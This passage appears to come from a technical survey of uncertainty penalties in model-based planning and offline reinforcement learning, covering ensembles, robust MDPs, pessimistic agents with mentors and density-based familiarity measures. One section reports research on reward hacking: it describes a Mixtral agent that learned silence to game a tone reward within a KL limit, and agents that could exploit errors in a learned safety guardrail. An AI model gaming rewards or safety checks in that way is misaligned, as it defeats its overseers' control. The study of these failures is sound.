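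Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the penalty. A prediction of 12 is no reason to lower a plan's score if the designer wants a cautious estimate of return. But if the designer wants to keep the agent in familiar states, disagreement matters whether the outlying prediction is high or low, because either is a sign that the data don't determine what will happen.

The minimum depends only on the lowest prediction, so a planner using it would still reject A if the other four members predicted 1,000. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum is the simplest form of *worst-case planning*, which picks the plan with the best return under the least favorable model in a given set. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction of the predictions, so it lies between the minimum and the mean. With five members, the worst 20% gives the minimum and the worst 100% gives the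 mean, which leaves only three settings in between.

A hard cut-off applies no penalty to disagreement below its threshold. The planner would choose B at a threshold of 1 and A at a threshold of 5. It also needs a fallback for when every candidate exceeds the threshold, which is most likely when the agent is already somewhere unfamiliar and most needs a sensible plan.

### Following one member or switching between them

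The table assumes that each member predicts the return of a whole plan, so a planner must use the same member from the first step of a prediction to the last. One version of PETS does this, and another picks a new member for every particle at every step.

Suppose five models predict a cart's speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters per second between them, and each model makes the same error at every step. If the planner uses one model for all ten one-second steps, and repeats this for each model, the predicted final positions have a standard deviation of 1 meter. If it instead picks a model at random at every step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 0.32 meters. Switching therefore makes the ensemble look about three times as certain, although the models haven't changed.

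Chua and colleagues argued for using the same ensemble member throughout a simulated trajectory because the true dynamics don't change from step to step. They found that the method of simulating particles made only a minor difference to performance, but their planner scored plans by the average predicted reward across particles. The method matters more for a planner that subtracts the spread of those predictions from the score.

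The textbook's listing instead moves the simulated agent to the members' average prediction at every step and restarts all the members from there. The measured spread in the cart's position is then 0.1 meters at each step, because the members' predictions can't drift apart over several steps. A penalty of this kind measures how much the members' predictions for the next step differ, and it can miss an error that builds up over the whole plan.

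### States, rewards or returns

Designers also have to choose which predictions to compare across the ensemble and how to combine the disagreements. *MOBODY* (2025) calculates the standard deviation of seven models' predictions for each dimension of the state and uses the largest. *WIMLE* (2026) averages the standard deviations for the reward and all the state dimensions. If a robot's state has 20 dimensions, and the standard deviation is 2 for the height of its body and zero for everything else, the largest is 2 and the average is about 0.1. Averaging can therefore hide the one disagreement that shows the robot might fall.

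Disagreement about states is also hard to combine into one score, because a planner has to compare meters with radians, or combine latent numbers that have no units. A weight chosen for one encoder may therefore be wrong for another. The ensemble members may also disagree about things that don't affect the task, such as the motion of a distant object.

Measuring disagreement in rewards or returns avoids these problems. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between any two members' reward predictions, summed over the players of a game. Evers and colleagues measure disagreement in the predicted return, which includes a learned estimate of the return beyond the horizon. The penalty is then in the same units as the return, which makes λ easier to interpret.

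However, the members can predict the same return but different locations for the agent. If five members predict that a robot will end up in five different rooms, each with a return of 9, the disagreement in return is 0, so a planner that uses this measure doesn't penalize the plan. The measure is suitable for protecting against overestimated returns, but not for keeping the agent in familiar states.

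### Adding up uncertainty over time

A planner that measures disagreement at every step has to combine those measurements into one penalty for the plan. For example, one ten-step plan might have a standard deviation of 0.3 at every step, while another has 2 at one step and 0 at the rest.

| Penalty before weighting | Steady disagreement | One spike | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of standard deviations | 3.0 | 2.0 | Spike |
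| Average standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.2 | Spike |
| Largest standard deviation | 0.3 | 2.0 | Steady |
| Sum of variances | 0.9 | 4.0 | Steady |

If all plans have the same length, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting λ can offset. If some plans end early, the sum favors them because it includes fewer penalties. Discounting the penalty, as the textbook's listing does, gives less weight to uncertainty late in the plan, even though the model's errors tend to be largest there.

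Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that errors in simulated rollouts often come in spikes, after which the rollout can return to valid states. This favors an uncertainty measure that reacts strongly to a single bad step, but ending the rollout at that step, as MOReL does, may discard valid states that would have followed.

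The last row of the table shows that even switching between standard deviation and variance can reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues' paper on walking robots specifies the variance of the five mean predictions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduced part of that work, found that the released code computes the standard deviation, and the original paper's first author confirmed that this was intended. So the penalty weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 in those experiments most likely multiplied a standard deviation, and anyone who reused them with the published formula would get a different penalty.

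### How noise gets into the score

For an ensemble of models that each predict a distribution, *WIMLE* gives the standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty:

total variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' own variances

The first term is the members' disagreement, and the second is the randomness they predict in the outcome. In the earlier driving example, if a left turn at the junction counts as −1 and a right turn as +1, every member predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The disagreement is then 0, but the total variance is 1.

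Several published penalties include the second term or consist entirely of it. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, as MOPO did in 2020. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several random predictions from one model and treats them as an ensemble. If the model is well trained, the spread of those samples measures how random the outcome is, not whether a second model trained on the same data would agree.

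Noise can also inflate a penalty meant to measure only disagreement between ensemble members. PETS with 20 particles and five members has four particles per member. To separate disagreement from noise, a planner can average each member's four returns and measure the spread of the five averages. But if chance alone gives each particle's return a standard deviation of 4, the average of four returns still has a standard deviation of 2. The averages from five identical members would then have a spread of about 2, which would look like disagreement. Using more particles per member would reduce this false disagreement but require more computation for every plan.

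There is little evidence that the choice of uncertainty score matters in practice. Yu and colleagues compared two penalties for MOPO, the noise predicted by the ensemble members and the disagreement between them. The two did about equally well on the D4RL tasks, but predicted noise did better on tasks that required the policy to depart from the recorded behavior. Averaging the predicted noise over members worked about as well as taking the largest value.

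But those results come from simulators with no randomness in their dynamics. There, predicted noise means the model can't fit the data at that point, which is a fair reason to distrust it. At a real junction, the same prediction may be correct. Chua and colleagues also warn that the variance a network predicts is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data.

### What more members change

Ensemble size affects some rules much more than others. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.54 for the lowest of ten and 2.51 for the lowest of 100. A designer who doubles the ensemble to improve its predictions therefore also makes the minimum rule more pessimistic, perhaps unintentionally. The standard deviation stays about the same as the ensemble grows, so a penalty weight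 chosen for five members should roughly suit ten.

The penalty used by Evers and colleagues shrinks as the ensemble grows. They subtract a multiple of the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of predictions. Four dynamics models and two value estimates produce eight predictions of each return, so their weight of 10 subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations. With 16 predictions, the same weight would subtract 2.5.

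A standard error measures how precisely the ensemble's average is known, assuming the predictions are independent. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are not independent, because several share a model, and that the formula therefore understates the uncertainty, but they report no practical problem. They apply the penalty only when the planner computes training targets for the policy, not when it chooses the agent's actions.

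Members of most ensembles make correlated errors because they learn from the same data and sometimes share part of their network. Suppose each member's error about a plan is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The lowest of five predictions is on average 0.82 below the true return, compared with 1.16 for independent members. With ten correlated members, the lowest is on average 1.09 below.

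The chance that every member overrates the plan changes far more.

| Number of members | Chance that all overrate, independent errors | Chance that all overrate, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

When all the members overrate a plan, the minimum of their predictions is also too high. This would almost never happen with ten independent members, but with correlated members it would still happen for one plan in eleven. A planner that compares thousands of candidates would therefore encounter many such plans. Making the members more diverse can thus help more than adding members.

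Most experiments on ensemble size test averaging. Lutter and colleagues used one member for each rollout and averaged the rewards. With models that make point predictions, an ensemble doubled the return on the ball-in-cup task and raised it by at most 20% on the others. Models that predict distributions gained more, on every task they could solve except balancing a pole on a cart. Using more than five members helped little, while computation grew in proportion to ensemble size. They concluded that ensembles alone don't prevent model exploitation.

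Larger ensembles performed better in more recent experiments. Evers and colleagues tested an agent that learned by acting and averaged returns over its dynamics models. They measured the area under its learning curve, which increases with faster learning and better final performance. Compared with one dynamics model, this area was 10% larger with two models, 22% larger with four and 33% larger with eight. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trained policies with ensembles of 100 and found that cutting them to 20 or 5 lowered performance, often moderately.

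An ensemble can also make planning worse. In a simulated navigation task from *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), three models together predicted more accurately than one, but planning with them led to collisions in 38% of episodes, compared with 14% for the single model.

### Which measure tracks the model's errors

Lu and colleagues carried out the main early comparison of uncertainty measures, testing six of them in MOPO, where the penalty applies while a policy trains. They compared each measure with the true error in the predicted next state in two ways. First, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data that a different policy had recorded in the same environment. Second, they trained policies without a penalty, picked the ones whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the steps the model had predicted for them in the true simulator.

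The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the error. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the steps in exactly the order of their errors, and 0 means that it doesn't help rank them.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
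| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first four measures did about equally well, though the total standard deviation and variance, which combine disagreement with predicted noise, did slightly better. The last two, which rely on the exact shape of the predicted distributions, did much worse. On HalfCheetah, every useful measure was less reliable for policies that exploit the model than for other recorded data. A check on held-out recordings would therefore make these penalties look better than they are, as with the reward models in Bakshi and Bose's experiments.

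Changing the number of ensemble members changed the scale of the measures that take a maximum, as expected from the calculation for the minimum. The standard deviation and variance changed least. Lu and colleagues found no single best ensemble size, because the best size depended on the task, the data and the measure.

They also tested whether the measures could pick out the worst 10% of steps. The total standard deviation ranked one of these steps above an ordinary one 90% of the time when "worst" meant the largest prediction error, and 79% of the time when it meant the greatest distance from the recorded data. The penalty is therefore better at finding the model's errors than at finding unfamiliar states.

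MOPO's average D4RL score rose from about 34 to 49 with the standard deviation as the penalty, rollouts of 20 steps and automatic adjustment of λ. An automated search over the uncertainty measure, λ, the rollout length and the number of ensemble members raised it to 65. The search selected the standard deviation or variance on nine of the twelve datasets and MOPO's original measure on the other three. But it changed all four settings at once, so the improvement doesn't show how much the measure matters. The variance brought large gains on HalfCheetah but never did well on Hopper, even though the standard deviation did.

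*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) tests a few of the combination rules inside a planner that simulates each candidate plan with five dynamics models. By default, the planner uses the highest of the five predicted returns to choose actions, which is meant to encourage exploration, and the median to compute training targets. This worked poorly on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes can end early, because the planner chose plans for which only one model predicted a high return. Using the median for actions and the minimum for training targets worked substantially better.

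The experiment changed both rules together, so the gain might have come from either. The median isn't very cautious. In the example with three plans, it would choose A because it ignores the one member that predicts 0. The study didn't test rules that subtract disagreement from the mean, leaving them for future work.

Evers and colleagues used a different rule, and caution again helped where a single bad prediction could end the episode. Their penalty helped on tasks that can end early, such as those where a humanoid can fall, but not on the others.

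## Planning against the worst plausible world

Scoring a plan by the lowest prediction in an ensemble applies a much older decision rule. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. This *minimax* rule (or maximin, when the outcomes are gains) works like a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst state of the world for that choice.

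The option the rule selects depends on which states the adversary can pick. If one of those states makes every option equally disastrous, all the options tie. If the real state is not one the adversary can pick, the outcome may be worse than the supposed worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism harmed a learning agent more than it helped.

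Campo and Morari brought the rule into model-predictive control in 1987. They considered a family of linear models, any of which might describe the system under control. Their controller chose the inputs that minimized the largest tracking error across the family, and for some families it could find them by linear programming. Ramírez, Alamo and colleagues noted in *Min-Max MPC based on a computationally efficient upper bound* (2006) that such controllers had seen limited use in industry because they needed heavy computation.

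### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which in practice are often poor estimates. A *robust MDP* replaces the single estimate with an *uncertainty set* U, such as every transition model inside a 95% confidence region. The planner then looks for the policy π that achieves

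max over π of [ min over models P in U of return(π, P) ]

If U is unrestricted, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may have to depend on the whole history, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the usual step-by-step methods still work if U is *rectangular*. In the basic version of this assumption, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. The value of a state s is then

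V(s) = max over actions a of { min over p in U(s,a) of [ reward + γ × expected V(next state) under p ] }

where U(s,a) contains the allowed probabilities for that state and action. A looser version lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links the choices for different actions within it.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by allowing the adversary to combine errors that could not occur together. Suppose a drone must fly to a site and back on a battery that lasts 25 minutes, with a steady wind blowing along the route in an unknown direction. A leg takes 14 minutes against the wind and 8 minutes with it, so the round trip takes 22 minutes in either case. A rectangular adversary can choose a headwind for both legs, which brings the total to 28 minutes, so the planner would reject the flight even though it would succeed whichever way the wind blows.

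Independent errors cause a similar problem. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the estimated reward at each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the adversary may lower every reward by two standard deviations, the plan's estimated total reward falls by 40. But the error in the total has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so lowering the total by two standard deviations would subtract only about 9. MOPO's penalty, with its theoretical weight, is pessimistic in the same way because it subtracts enough to cover the worst possible error at every step.

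The extra caution is justified if the errors occur together. A car whose model was trained on dry roads will underestimate braking distances at every bend on a snowy route, so a journey with the worst case at every bend is realistic. Assuming the worst case at every step also suits conditions that change during a plan, such as a wind that can reverse while the drone is at the site.

Uncertainty sets that link the errors in different states are less cautious. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two sets numerically. The set in which a few shared factors drove the transitions gave a less pessimistic worst-case estimate than the set that let the adversary choose separately in each state, and the two robust policies did about equally well on the estimated model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers several such alternatives, including a "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice"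 set, which limits how often the adversary can depart from the best estimate.

Cohen and Hutter raised a different objection to the methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, which assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. To get that knowledge, an agent would have to explore everywhere, including the failure states that a robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

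Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that uses Bayes' rule to get its set of plausible worlds and doesn't need to have visited every state. It starts with a countable class of world models that each predict the next observation and reward from the entire history. Every model has a positive prior weight, and the agent updates the weights after each observation. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
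2. It calculates the value of each policy under every model in this set and keeps the lowest.
3. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. It decides whether to carry out that policy's action or let a mentor choose the action instead.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The first three predict that an untried action is worth 0.9, and the fourth predicts 0. All four predict that a familiar action is worth 0.6. With β = 0.90, the set contains only the first three models, so the agent tries the untried action. With β = 0.96, the set also includes the fourth, so the agent chooses the familiar action. The worst case here has to be one complete model, whereas a rectangular adversary can combine parts of different models.

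A pessimistic agent on its own might never learn that an untried action is safe. The mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, provides the missing experience. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its current beliefs. It calculates how well the mentor would do in that world and defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

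### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the true value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. This happens because a model that keeps making wrong predictions loses weight and drops out of the set. The remaining models correctly predict what happens when the agent follows its own policy or the mentor's.

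Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world model. The constant c comes from a pessimistic twin of that model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight always stays at the same fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

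Designers don't have to define E or even think of it in advance, as long as the model class contains the twin. This formalizes the goal of an uncertainty penalty, but for unprecedented events instead of unfamiliar states.

The required β can be extremely close to 1. Suppose the agent has watched the mentor for so long that w is close to 1, and that a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its program. If describing E takes 20 bits, c is about one in a million. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β must then be about 0.00000001. Most real accidents would take far more than 20 bits to describe, and each additional bit halves the allowed value of 1 − β.

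The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented accident will also avoid any unprecedented success that is equally simple to describe. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing differently among familiar actions. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

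### Testing the premises

Both theorems assume that the model class contains the true world. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class contains essentially every world that a program could simulate. But no computer can work with such a class, and they say the agent is tractable only when its models are very simple. A class small enough to use, such as neural networks of one fixed size, almost certainly leaves out the real world, so it has no true model for the pessimistic twin to copy.

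Planning is as demanding as updating beliefs. The paper's algorithm evaluates every possible history up to its horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10^414 possible histories.

Their algorithm also takes the minimum over models at every step, while the agent's definition takes it once for a whole policy. The adversary can therefore switch models along the way, like the rectangular adversary in the drone example. Switching cannot raise a policy's score, so the safety argument still applies, but the agent may be more cautious than the definition requires.

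The mentor's competence matters for both theorems. An incompetent mentor sets a low standard for the agent to match. A careless one may cause the accident first, and the safety theorem then no longer rules out the agent repeating it, because the accident is no longer unprecedented. The mentor must also be available whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero. A robot planning from offline data can't ask the person who made the recordings, though a trusted backup controller could take over.

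Even when all the premises hold, the performance theorem describes only the long run. We can't use it to predict how well the agent will perform after a million steps or how often it will have asked for help by then. Cohen and Hutter point out that total losses can't be bounded in fully general environments, because some contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

### When staying close to an imitator fails

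A simpler safeguard, used in many systems, is to keep the agent's actions close to those of a trusted person. Language model developers do this during training by rewarding the model for good answers while limiting its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an imitator, a model that only predicts what people would write. The divergence measures how much evidence the agent's behavior gives, on average, that the imitator did not produce it.

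Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this limit can fail in novel situations. When a careful imitator has no record of how a person acts in a situation, it can't rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives those actions some probability. A reward-seeking agent can find these actions and take them often. Simple behaviors are especially easy to exploit, because an imitator that favors simple explanations gives them more probability.

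They prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while diverging only modestly from the imitator. The limit on this divergence depends mainly on how much code it takes to describe the agent's goal and the event. More demonstrations barely help, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. One copy played a student, and an agent playing the teacher earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The agent's divergence from Mixtral's predictions was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned the agent the middling reward for a neutral reply. An automated judge preferred the original model's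 teaching to this agent's 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a behavior that the imitator would produce in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Over a long conversation, 10 nats is a small amount per word, so a limit that looks strict at each step can still permit a complete change of behavior. The experiment supports the claim that agents amplify simple behaviors, but it doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple, which the theorem also requires.

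The proposed remedy uses the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose three equally plausible models assign the following probabilities.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
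| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent limited by the average can always choose C and diverge from the average by only 2.3 nats. Choosing C makes the divergence from the minimum infinite, so no finite limit allows it. The minimums add up to 0.7, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within that distance of the person. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

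### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the worst case to check individual actions. Their guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it a probability of harm above a chosen threshold. They compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority could outvote that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be lower than the correct member's prediction.

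A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts is never below the true probability.

The guardrail was tested on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also made the agent miss most of the reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values worked about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

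The theorem often understated the formula's reliability. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but most of these overestimates were for the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the amount of computation required among the open problems. Another is that a neural network used to approximate the exact calculation would make errors. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would be another case of model exploitation, this time of the safety check.

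### How a five-member ensemble differs

The theorems do not apply to a planner that takes the lowest prediction of five neural networks. They are about sets of models that contain the true world with high probability, include every model with enough posterior weight, and change after each observation. The ensemble has five models because that is what the designer's budget allowed. None of them is likely to be exactly right, and nothing ensures that together they cover the plausible alternatives. With offline data, the models also stay the same however badly they predict what happens next.

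Even five models drawn at random from the correct posterior would not be enough. Suppose a model with 1% of the posterior weight predicts that a plan will end in disaster. With β = 0.995, Cohen and Hutter's set must include that model, but five draws would miss it 95% of the time. A 95% chance of including it would require 299 draws.

Ordinary ensemble members are not even random draws from a posterior. Training only fits each network to the recorded data, and nothing in that process produces a network that fits all the data but predicts disaster outside them. MOReL comes closer by explicitly adding a bad outcome, the HALT state, to the model, but it still relies on ensemble disagreement to decide where the unknown region begins.

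Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may be a step toward approximating their set of plausible models. But they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble when catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant alternatives.

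## Model disagreement and data density as measures of familiarity

The members of an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the agent is in a familiar state. Some planners therefore estimate *data density*, which is how common a state or state-action pair is in the training data. Density depends on whether the data contain the case at all, rather than on whether they determine the model's prediction, as disagreement does.

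### Two definitions and four hard cases

For a state s and action a, let fᵢ(s,a) be the next state that member i of a K-member ensemble predicts. Then

disagreement(s,a) = standard deviation of f₁(s,a), …, f_K(s,a)

If p(s,a) is the density of the pair in the training data, a natural penalty is

−log p(s,a) = −log p(s) − log p(a|s)

The first term on the right is large when the state is rare in the data. The second is large when the action is rare in that state, even if the state is common. Some planners penalize only one of the two.

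Zidan and colleagues interpret high disagreement as it usually is, as a sign that the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. But disagreement can also be high in familiar states or low in unfamiliar ones. Suppose a robot arm's model is trained on recordings of the arm pushing a box around a table. Most recordings show the middle of the table, where some loose blocks lie. A few show the left side, and none shows the area near the right edge.

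| Case | Disagreement | Penalty on rare states | Penalty on rare state-action pairs | Penalty wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side: few recordings, but the box slides as usual | Low | High | High | Depends on the aim |
| Loose blocks: many recordings, but they scatter unpredictably | Often high | Low | Low | Low |
| Middle: a push far harder than any on record | Usually high | Low | High | High |
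| Past the right-hand edge: no recordings, and every member predicts that the box slides on in midair | Low | High | High | High |

Whether a planner should penalize states with little data depends on why the designer wants a penalty. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that a model may generalize well in such states if the pattern is simple, so a planner that avoids them misses good actions. A designer who wants familiar states for their own sake would still want the penalty.

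In principle, the networks should disagree little about the loose blocks, because with enough data they would all predict the same average outcome or the same spread of outcomes. But how the blocks scatter depends on details of contact that cameras can't see, and each network may fit different chance events in a limited set of recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the plain variance of an ensemble's predictions mixes this randomness with lack of knowledge. Penalizing that variance would drive the robot away from the most familiar part of the table. If scattered blocks are a problem, the designer can penalize them separately.

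A planner's measure of familiarity needs to cover actions as well as states. A penalty on rare states does not discourage the hard push, because the box starts in the most common place on the table. A penalty on model disagreement usually does, because networks extrapolate differently to new actions as well as to new states.

Each signal is about the same on the left side as at the right-hand edge, because in both places the data are thin and the models agree. If no recording had reached the left side at all, the data could not show that the box is safe there and will fall on the right. The designer has to choose between penalizing disagreement, which lets the robot use both places and risks dropping the box, and penalizing low density, which keeps the robot out of both even though the left side is safe.

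### Penalizing states that an autoencoder cannot rebuild

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a familiarity penalty to planning with DINO-WM. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a small random code and rebuilds the input from that code. A VAE learns to rebuild inputs like its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input.

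1. DINO-WM's image encoder turns the training images into latent states, and the VAE trains on these.
2. At planning time, CEM draws action sequences, and the world model predicts a latent state after each action.
3. The VAE rebuilds every predicted state, and the planner records the mean squared difference between the state and its reconstruction.
4. CEM searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, which is the distance from the last predicted state to the goal plus a weight w times the sum of the reconstruction errors.

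They tested this in a simulator on three tasks: pushing a pile of small particles, pushing a rope, and picking up and placing a cloth. They trained on deliberately small sets of random actions, with 100 trajectories for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. The table gives the Chamfer distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes per task. Lower is better, and w = 0 is ordinary DINO-WM.

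| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results use the best weight for each task, which reduced the distance by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. A single weight of 0.25 would have helped on all three tasks, although the reduction for the rope would have been 18% instead of 27%. The cloth results fluctuate as the weight rises, which suggests that five scenes are too few to find the best weight or measure the gain precisely. Jing and Boularias also observed that predicted images matched the real outcomes more closely with the penalty, as expected if the planner is exploiting the model less.

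The VAE receives only the predicted states, so it can detect an untried action if the model predicts a strange result, but not if the model wrongly predicts an ordinary one. The failing DINO-WM plans that Tian and colleagues found on Wall had wrongly predicted ordinary states, and their distance from the training data didn't identify them. Jing and Boularias compared their penalty only with no penalty, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would have done better.

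### Sampling from a model of past behavior

A planner can also control familiarity by limiting the actions it considers. MBOP (model-based offline planning), which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, introduced, trains three ensembles on the recorded data. One predicts the next state and reward, another predicts the action that the recorded controller would take, and the last estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. The planner builds each candidate in this way:

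1. It picks one ensemble member and uses it throughout the trajectory.
2. The behavior model proposes an action, given the current state and the previous action. The planner adds random noise and mixes the result with the matching action from its last plan.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next state, and the planner averages the reward predictions of all the members.
4. After the last step, the planner adds the estimated later return.

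MBOP then averages the candidates in the same way as MPPI. It does not subtract a penalty for model disagreement. Its safeguard corresponds to the p(a|s) term because it keeps actions close to what the recorded controller would have done, which limits unfamiliar states only indirectly.

On a cart-pole swing-up task with 5,000 recorded steps, the behavior model alone scored 229 and MBOP scored 803. Replacing the behavior model with random sampling reduced MBOP's score to 606. But also removing the estimate of later return raised it to 727, so the benefit of the behavior model depends on the rest of the planner. The scores of all these planners varied widely, with standard deviations above 100.

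MBOP works best when the recordings come from one consistent controller. On the D4RL datasets that mix the experience of many partially trained policies, it scored 12.4 on Hopper and 9.7 on Walker2d, compared with 67.5 and 39.0 for MOPO. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attributed the low scores to the behavior model. Each of its networks predicts a single action, so if the vehicle steers left around an obstacle in half the recordings and right in the other half, the network may learn to predict driving straight ahead. That action would then count as familiar even though it appears in none of the recordings.

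Zhan and colleagues loosened this restriction in MOPP (model-based offline planning with trajectory pruning), and used disagreement to filter out the bad plans that this allows. Their behavior model predicts a distribution over actions, which the planner widens. At each step, the planner samples several actions from the widened distribution and keeps the one with the highest estimated long-term value. It then measures disagreement at every step as the largest squared difference between any two ensemble members' predictions, and removes any trajectory with a step above a cut-off. If fewer than 20% of the trajectories remain, the planner adds back those with the lowest total disagreement until 20% remain.

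This rule always leaves the agent with a plan, but it can keep bad ones. In a Walker2d experiment, moderately wider sampling improved MOPP's performance, and pruning helped. With very wide sampling, performance dropped because most of the candidates were bad and the 20% rule still kept some of them. An intermediate cut-off did better than a very strict or very loose one.

Zhan and colleagues based the cut-off on the 85th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data, so about 15% of the recorded steps would fail it. If those steps were scattered at random, about 28% of two-step stretches of the recordings and 80% of ten-step stretches would contain at least one failing step. For long plans, the cut-off might therefore reject most of the behavior it is meant to allow, and which plans are kept would depend on the 20% rule.

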